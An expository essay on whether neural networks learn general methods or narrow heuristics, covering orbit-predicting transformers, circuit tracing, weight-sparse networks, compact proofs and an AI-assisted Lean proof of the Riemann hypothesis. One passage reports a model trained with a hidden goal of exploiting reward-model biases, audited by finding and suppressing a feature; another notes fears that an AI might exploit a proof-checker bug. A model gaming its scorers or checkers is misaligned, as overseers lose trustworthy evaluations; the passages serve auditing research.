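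### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that can be reused on many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

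They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions in systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it further on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. According to Newton, the size of this force is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

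where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet twice as far from its sun should feel a quarter of the force. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn the new task.

It did badly. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, its predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

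F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search found Newton's law when the predictions came from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it uses separate heuristics for different tasks.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometers wide, and given each interval its own token. To an untrained network, two neighboring intervals are as unrelated as any other two tokens, so it has to learn from the data which ones are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't work out the distances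 it needed to calculate the force.

They therefore trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet per system, and entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, because otherwise the networks' own errors built up quickly. The method the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. The table gives the share of variation in each quantity that probes could recover from the networks' internal numbers.

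| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

A little mathematics explains the difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

With only two positions, the network has to compute the acceleration, and therefore the force, as in Newton's method. With 100 positions, it can use Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse and continuing along the curve. The networks that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, because an error in any one position matters less when there are more positions, so training did not favor Newton's method over Kepler's.

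Fitting ellipses is a real method with a limited range. It works for any single planet orbiting a sun, but it would fail if a second large planet pulled the first off course. Vafa and colleagues' test could show that a network didn't use Newton's law, but it couldn't show that the network had no method.

Liu and colleagues' networks haven't passed the original test either. Probes show that the networks contain information about the force, which is a weaker result than learning a new task quickly. The strength of the sun's gravity was also constant in their data, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass.

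Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello show why that distinction matters. As described earlier, probes can read the state of the board from a network trained on Othello moves. Vafa and colleagues trained such networks on small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, then checked whether they gave the same answer when different games led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703, and an identical transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.708.

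The transformer had apparently learned to track which moves were legal and not much else. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. That is enough for predicting moves, but not for a task such as working out which player has more discs.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers disputed whether a test had shown what language models could do. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player can move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

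A short rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the others on top of it. The solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

The models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks, but their accuracy fell to about zero as the number of disks grew. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

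Critics replied that the test required the models to write out every move. If a move takes about ten tokens, a solution for fifteen disks takes more than 300,000, which was more than the models could produce in one answer. Models could write a correct program to print the moves when asked for one. The critics also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles the study counted as failures had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs of people cannot all get across in a boat that holds three.

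The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right. The objection about length explains the results for the tallest towers but not for ten disks, where the solution takes only about 10,000 tokens and small mistakes may matter more. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves without an error, and one that gets 99% right has almost no chance. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even when a model uses a sound method and only occasionally makes a mistake.

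A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi is also limited evidence of a method, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorized the solution. A version with unfamiliar rules would be a better test. The models in the Apple study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

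Even if a network answers every possible input perfectly, we may not know how well it would adapt to a changed problem. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so the finished picture shows the network's answer to every possible input.

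One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed goal. The researchers then trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures match, but the networks produce them in very different ways. Each neuron's output also forms a picture, so the researchers could see how each network builds up the skull.

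The researchers call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". Fractured means the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, like a program with the same code copied into many files. Entangled means things that should be separate affect each other. In a network that draws people, for example, changing the hair color might also change the leaves in the background. The evolved network came much closer to having one part for each feature, with little interference between parts. Varying its individual weights produced far more meaningful variations of the skull than varying the trained network's weights did.

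If large models are fractured this way, they could do well on familiar problems and still be poor at reusing what they know. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. If it learned a better way to add in calculus, its arithmetic in physics wouldn't improve.

So far this is a hypothesis about large models, supported by experiments on very small ones. The network trained by gradient descent only had to match one finished picture, so nothing in its training rewarded keeping the parts of the skull separate. Picbreeder's visitors chose among variations at each step, which may have favored networks that vary in sensible ways. A language model learns from a huge range of tasks, which could encourage parts that are shared across tasks. Naganna and colleagues found some evidence of this in arithmetic neurons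 that work across bare sums, word problems and code. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always leads to fractured networks.

### Learning speed as a clue to the method

Two networks that give the same answers by different methods may differ in what they can learn next. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters propose identifying a network's method by how quickly the network learns related tasks. Similarly, people usually learn tennis faster if they already play badminton.

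Their simplest experiment used 100 small networks trained to compute 2x + 2. One way is to double x and then add 2, and another is to add 1 to x and then double the result. Both methods always give the same answer, but they need different amounts of change to perform other tasks.

| New task | From "double, then add 2" | From "add 1, then double" |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | One change: multiply by 4 | Two changes: add ½, then multiply by 4 |
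| 4x + 4 | Two changes: multiply by 4, then add 4 | One change: multiply by 4 |

The researchers trained each network further on six pairs of tasks like these. If a network learned the task predicted by one method faster in at least five pairs, they assigned it that method. They classified 13 networks as "double, then add 2" and 54 as "add 1, then double", and left 33 unclassified. If each pair were a coin toss, only about 22 of the 100 networks would have received a label.

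The networks' answers, internal activity and weights hardly reflected these labels. In two further experiments on networks that classify pictures of shapes, learning speed again separated the networks into groups that the other measures couldn't reliably tell apart. The test therefore seems to detect a real difference between networks, but it is less clear that they use different algorithms.

Morrison and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, with a tiny network they built by hand to double x and then add 2. When they trained it in the ordinary way, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as its structure would suggest. When they trained the same starting network with a rule that also pushed the weights to be similar to each other, it learned 4x + 4 faster. So how easily a network can reuse what it has learned depends partly on how people train it next.

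## How much of a trained network researchers can read

Learning speed gives only an indirect clue to a network's method. Studying the network itself is more direct. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can inspect everything in a network, but its complexity makes the method hard to work out.

Language models are hard to read partly because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept is a direction in a plane and the directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at full strength, a detector for either of the others reads −0.5, which a typical neuron turns into zero. The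 detectors therefore work well as long as the concepts rarely appear together, though if all three do, they cancel out. But at least one of the two neurons responds to all three concepts, so a researcher learns very little from looking at that neuron alone.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used to trace the calculation of 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method builds a more readable substitute for the model's neurons and traces the calculation through that substitute.

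Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word. The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks using a much larger set of units called features. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features. Its training minimizes

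reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate. In the largest transcoder for Haiku, an average of 235 features were active for each token. Many features respond to something people can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

The researchers then replaced the neuron blocks with the transcoder. The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement's top choice of next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set left out the easiest cases by including only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

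To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's, and by fixing the attention at its values in the original. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error terms supply part of the answer without explaining it.

The next step is to draw a graph of influences. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. The influence of one feature on another is

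influence = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

With attention fixed, the influences on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that favors the answer "Austin" gets 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for capitals and 0.8 from error terms. Its total input is 4.0, and the graph doesn't explain the fifth that comes from error terms.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes that matter least. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off between the graph's size and its completeness for one prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness here is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for.

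| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (the default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

Researchers then group related features by hand and name the groups. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they change the features' signals in the original and check whether the effects match the graph.

Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a path inside the model from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

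This is good evidence of a reusable step. A lookup table could store "Austin" next to "Dallas" without representing Texas, so there would be nothing to swap. But the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine the two-step method with a shortcut.

### What the traces leave out

The Anthropic researchers informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and they say that even in those, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

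The transcoder's error in reproducing the neurons' output is one measure of what researchers can't read. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The missing part might matter a great deal on one prompt and not at all on another, so Haiku's figure doesn't mean that a fifth of its behavior is unexplained. In one test, someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

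Holding attention fixed also hides how the model chooses which earlier words to use. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the method. Earlier research on small transformers had found attention components that look for a previous occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. This rule is short and works for any name, so it is the kind of reusable method that the compact-algorithm view predicts, but circuit tracing can't detect it.

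The intervention tests are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. When they compared the replacement model with the original more systematically, the two responded similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer.

A transcoder can make one kind of method look like another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders on a small logical model whose workings are known in advance. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same behavior. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related effect on a prompt about Copenhagen. Separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder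 merged into the first layer.

Flattening a chain of steps can make a compact method look like a long list, which matters for the dispute over narrow rules. Suppose a model knows the states of 1,000 cities and the answers to ten questions about each of 50 states. If it works in two steps, it needs 1,000 facts about cities and 500 about states. A description that goes straight from city to answer needs 10,000 facts. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's arithmetic as a "Graph of Heuristics", but we can't be sure how much of that impression comes from the transcoder.

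Ameisen and colleagues explain why some narrow rules are unavoidable. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. A feature that detected in one step whether two digits add up to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, paired differently, so the feature would also be active for at least one of those, which is wrong. The network therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits before it can have a general one, so finding these narrow features doesn't show that it lacks a general method.

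Researchers may be able to do without the substitute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own neurons can describe its activity as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders, a related kind of substitute. They trace circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids any mismatch between a substitute and the original model. The neurons may still be harder to label, since Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly less interpretable than transcoder features.

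### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

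The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task with everything else in the network frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" networks that predicted code equally well.

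The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The network can then close the quotation with the matching mark.

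Another circuit decides whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checking whether the average passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the network correctly writes two closing brackets. In 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so it wrongly writes only one.

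Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full network did make it on long lists. They could also make the network close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are impressive because the explanation predicted errors on new inputs. They also show that a compact, readable method can be a heuristic.

Dense networks of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, which suggests that sparse and dense networks count brackets in a similar way. Gao and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to write the other mark.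 The effect was weaker in a second task, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

The main drawback of a sparse network is that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense network of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect this method to produce frontier models or fully explain existing ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency "terrible" but thinks the clean circuits are worth it. In dense networks, superposition creates interference weights, which connect unrelated features. Researchers have to separate these from the connections that matter, whereas a sparse network has few connections to begin with.

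Reading the circuits also takes time. Gao and colleagues examined only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the team doubts it could have traced this circuit without knowing the task.

Sparse training also affects which solutions a network learns, much as weight decay did in the clock network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, which isn't true of dense models. A dense network might contain the same circuits in a tangled form or solve the task in a less orderly way. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that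 "fundamentally defy simple description", as the fourth view holds.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

Deciding whether an explanation is good usually involves some human judgment. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, that a good explanation should lead to a short proof that the network is accurate. Wu and colleagues later applied this test to the permutation networks.

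Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.44. Even if the other three numbers are all just 1 below the largest, together they get only 3/3.44, or 87%, as much attention as it does. The network therefore outputs the largest number if the copying works properly.

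The longest proof runs the network on all 64^4 (16,777,216) possible inputs, which requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted mixture of the numbers it reads. If the network is right on certain simplified inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixtures, so the proof has to consider at most 64^3 (262,144) combinations of numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

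| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use simplified inputs | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row takes about four million times less work than the brute-force proof, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. This would be impossible if the network looked up each answer separately, because we could not infer one entry from another. A short proof with a high guarantee is therefore strong evidence of a compact method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) praises the approach for measuring an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

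The 70.2% guarantee is much lower than the true accuracy because the proof has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If 100 unexplained parts each add an error of +1 or −1 at random, the total error is typically around 10, but the proof must allow for 100. In Gross and colleagues' networks, one such worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting guarantee was useless.

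They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, a network could use a compact method that people understand correctly and still have no compact proof. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would be less certain.

These networks have one layer and no blocks of neurons, so they are far simpler than a language model. Researchers have since applied the approach to clock addition. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main difficulty with larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores building the proofs from a sparse crosscoder instead, which is another readable substitute and has features shared across layers.

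### When several circuits fit the same behavior

Different methods can give exactly the same answers. For example, doubling x and then adding 2 gives the same result as adding 1 to x and then doubling. A large network could contain circuits for both methods, and a researcher who found either circuit could show that it was enough to do the task.

The February 2026 post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the OpenAI experiments with simple English sentences. Sparse networks again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But the pruning program also found circuits for a nonsense task that the network had never learned, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this task right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary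 task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

Pruning is itself a search, and it could succeed here because it has so many sets of nodes to choose from. If the program picks 30 nodes from 10,000, there are around 10^87 possible sets, so specifying one takes about 290 bits of information. The task has only ten names, so recording which of the two words follows each name takes just 10 bits. The choice of nodes could therefore easily contain the rule, even if the network never used it.

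A second experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The program pruned the network using only sentences with one man and one woman. In those sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the sex of the first name or by taking the opposite sex to the second. Out of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 found a circuit that did well enough. Many of these circuits used only the second rule, which always fails when both names are male or both are female. The full network got 81% of such same-sex sentences right, so it must have been using something better than the second rule.

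Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original. Part of the problem may come from a step that rescales the network's signals before the final output. Pruning weakens the signals, so this step amplifies them more, and a small push toward the right word is then enough to determine the output. Keeping the original rescaling required much larger circuits.

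The post also mentions earlier studies in which similar pruning of networks with random weights produced good results on image tasks. A commenter replied that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that doesn't mean a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. That's fair, but researchers want to know whether the full network uses the circuit, and finding the circuit doesn't show this if the same search can also find one in a random network.

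The post's author blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The post's experiments removed nodes, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. The author thinks freezing may give more faithful circuits. A commenter suggests testing a circuit by changing random or deliberately awkward selections of the nodes outside it. If the network relies on the circuit, most of these changes shouldn't affect its answers. The author also expects circuit tracing to be more faithful, because it doesn't choose features directly for how well they reproduce the right answer, but says that someone should check.

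Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see a more general gap between experiments and the conclusions researchers draw from them. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Removing a part can show that it matters without showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary silencing had disturbed other parts of the brain, so it didn't isolate what the region does. Networks can also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the part look less important than it is.

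Some researchers recommend stating in advance what a part of the network is supposed to do and predicting which signals should change and which should stay the same. The Dallas experiment met this standard reasonably well, since suppressing the Dallas features affected the Texas features and left the features for capitals almost unchanged.

Hu and colleagues also offer some hope that rival explanations can be reconciled. In the studies they cite, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training stages, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. Likewise, separate runs of a feature-finding method can produce different features that together cover the same space. This fits Seiller's distinction between an algorithm and the programs that implement it. Researchers who disagree about the parts may still agree about the method, but the dispute over permutations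 shows that they need to demonstrate that agreement.

### Frontier models and smaller goals

Researchers' most complete explanations are still of very small networks trained on one task. For the clock network, they replaced most of the neurons with formulas, and for the largest-of-four networks, they proved a minimum accuracy. They have no comparable result for Haiku, only selected examples. Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024 as a lightweight model, so these examples are also weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

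A language model can contain more than stored phrases. When researchers asked the language model Haiku for a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports that features used for addition were active in different contexts that required a sum. Features that work across several languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller model. This comparison of only two models is modest evidence that reuse increases with size. Almost every prompt involved several mechanisms working in parallel, as Beckmann and Queloz emphasize in their survey of the evidence. The question of whether the model uses an algorithm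 or a set of heuristics may therefore have no single answer, even for one sentence.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to study such a mixture. Beckmann and Queloz call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many interesting results but no shared framework. Simon and colleagues describe current understanding of deep learning as "primitive" and note that developers still find most training methods by trial and error.

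Some researchers have responded by aiming for less than a full account of a network. Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts overall quantities, such as how a network's performance changes during training, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory could explain why training works without identifying the method in any particular network. Simon and colleagues expect it to complement the study of circuits, which they compare to biology.

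Other researchers want tools that are useful even if the explanation is incomplete. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 papers with this aim. The approach is to find the part of a model that affects some behavior, then adjust it to make the model safer, more capable or cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues suggest "seeking to understand less" by training a sparse network to match a frontier model only on an important topic, such as deception or refusing requests.

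Researchers can steer a model without knowing how it computes its answers. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The experiment showed that the feature influences what the model writes, but it did not show whether the model reasons about bridges with a compact procedure or thousands of separate rules.

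*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes a more practical example. Researchers had trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias favored poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The team found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short prompts they tried in chat format, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. Suppressing this feature and a few related ones lowered the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

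This result is useful for anyone checking a model for hidden goals, and it didn't require a full account of the network. But the team already knew the goal, which made the features easier to recognize. They also found that when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another of its biases, most of the influence came through pathways that bypassed these features.

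## AI proofs that are correct before they are understood

Mathematicians can rely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody can yet explain the argument from beginning to end, much as researchers can steer a model they don't fully understand. The proof is public, so anyone can search it for ideas to reuse, whereas Claude's network is hard to study from outside Anthropic.

### The four-color theorem

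In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois set a precedent by proving that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries have the same color. They supposed that some maps need a fifth color and considered the smallest one. They drew up a list of 1,834 arrangements of countries, later cut to 1,482, and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then ran for more than a thousand hours to show that the map can't contain any of them, because each would lead to an even smaller map that also needs five colors. The two results contradict each other, so four colors are always enough.

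Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof because no person could check all the cases by hand. It also gave no short reason why the answer is four. But its plan was a reusable method that mathematicians could follow, and they used both halves of it on other problems. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues carried out the same plan with only 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier checked a complete version with Coq, a program similar to Lean.

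### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge had been preparing for the Riemann hypothesis since his student days. Maier dates the steps that led to the proof from 6 October to 16 November 2026. They started from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. (A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, like the clock with 113 hours.)

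Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. For example, (x − 3)^2 has a zero at 3 that counts twice, or has multiplicity 2. If we can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions. For the same degree, a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

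Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work toward a setting where something similar seemed possible, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

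Alpöge worked with Claude for months on a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. An analogy with a solved problem suggested what to look for, and an expert kept choosing the direction. Quanta Magazine contrasts this work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt (summarized in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge also describes a lot of confusion during the work. Without a count of the failed attempts, we can't rule out Zador's comparison with Deep Blue.

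The Lean files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and, according to Maier, no comments. Alpöge had also produced a draft in ordinary prose with Claude, but he considered it unreadable and never published it. The draft ran past 250,000 pages, which would take four years to read at one page every two minutes, 40 hours a week. Its first theorem began with the statement that any number other than one half is either more or less than one half.

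### What the checkers established

To trust a Lean proof, people have to read only the statement and can leave the rest to the computer. Here the statement is one line long: every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It was already defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had examined it long before there was a proof.

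Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement without a hidden redefinition, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four to their satisfaction within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own version of the theorem.

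The fourth question had become more pressing during the year because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in programs like Lean's kernel, the small program that approves each step of a proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving a theorem. He had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he still wrote con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false result, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

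Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker con-leche accepted the complete proof in three and a quarter minutes using 64 threads. The exported proof is almost 62 gigabytes and contains about 1.47 million declarations, such as definitions and theorems. Other checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, also accepted it.

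The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, as is its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, the proof does not cover some wider families, such as Dedekind zeta functions.

A theorem is reusable even if its proof isn't. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can now drop the assumption. Maier gives the example of Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of a number's divisors. For every whole number n above 5,040,

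sum of the divisors of n < e^γ × n × ln ln n

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The limit fails at 5,040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, while the right-hand side is about 19,237. Mathematicians already knew that the inequality holds for all larger numbers if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. When someone combined the new proof with an existing Lean proof of that link, the inequality followed, and nobody had to understand a theta lift. This is like reading an entry from a table. It doesn't help with a problem that needs the argument itself.

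### The argument in outline

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the argument into three steps. The first concerns how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. One way to measure this is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. For y = 10, Λ(n) is nonzero when n is 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9. The terms for these numbers add up to 9.11, and the rest of the formula subtracts 7.25, so G(10) is about 1.86.

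Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G that grows like y raised to the zero's real part. If all the nontrivial zeros have real part ½, then G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of ln 2π (about 1.84), apart from a small term that dies away. At y = 10, this allows a difference of about 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.02. A zero with real part 0.6 would instead add a wave that grows like y^0.6. Even if that wave started out tiny, it would grow 100 times as much as √y by the time y reached 10^20, and it would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √y.

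Alpöge and Claude's central estimate is a ceiling on certain combinations of sums like G. For any small ε, they construct combinations that stay below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout a stretch of numbers from Y to Y^(3/2), and they can find such stretches as far along the number line as they like. One stretch might run from 10^100 to 10^150. This step uses the chain of theta lifts, along with a large amount of other number theory.

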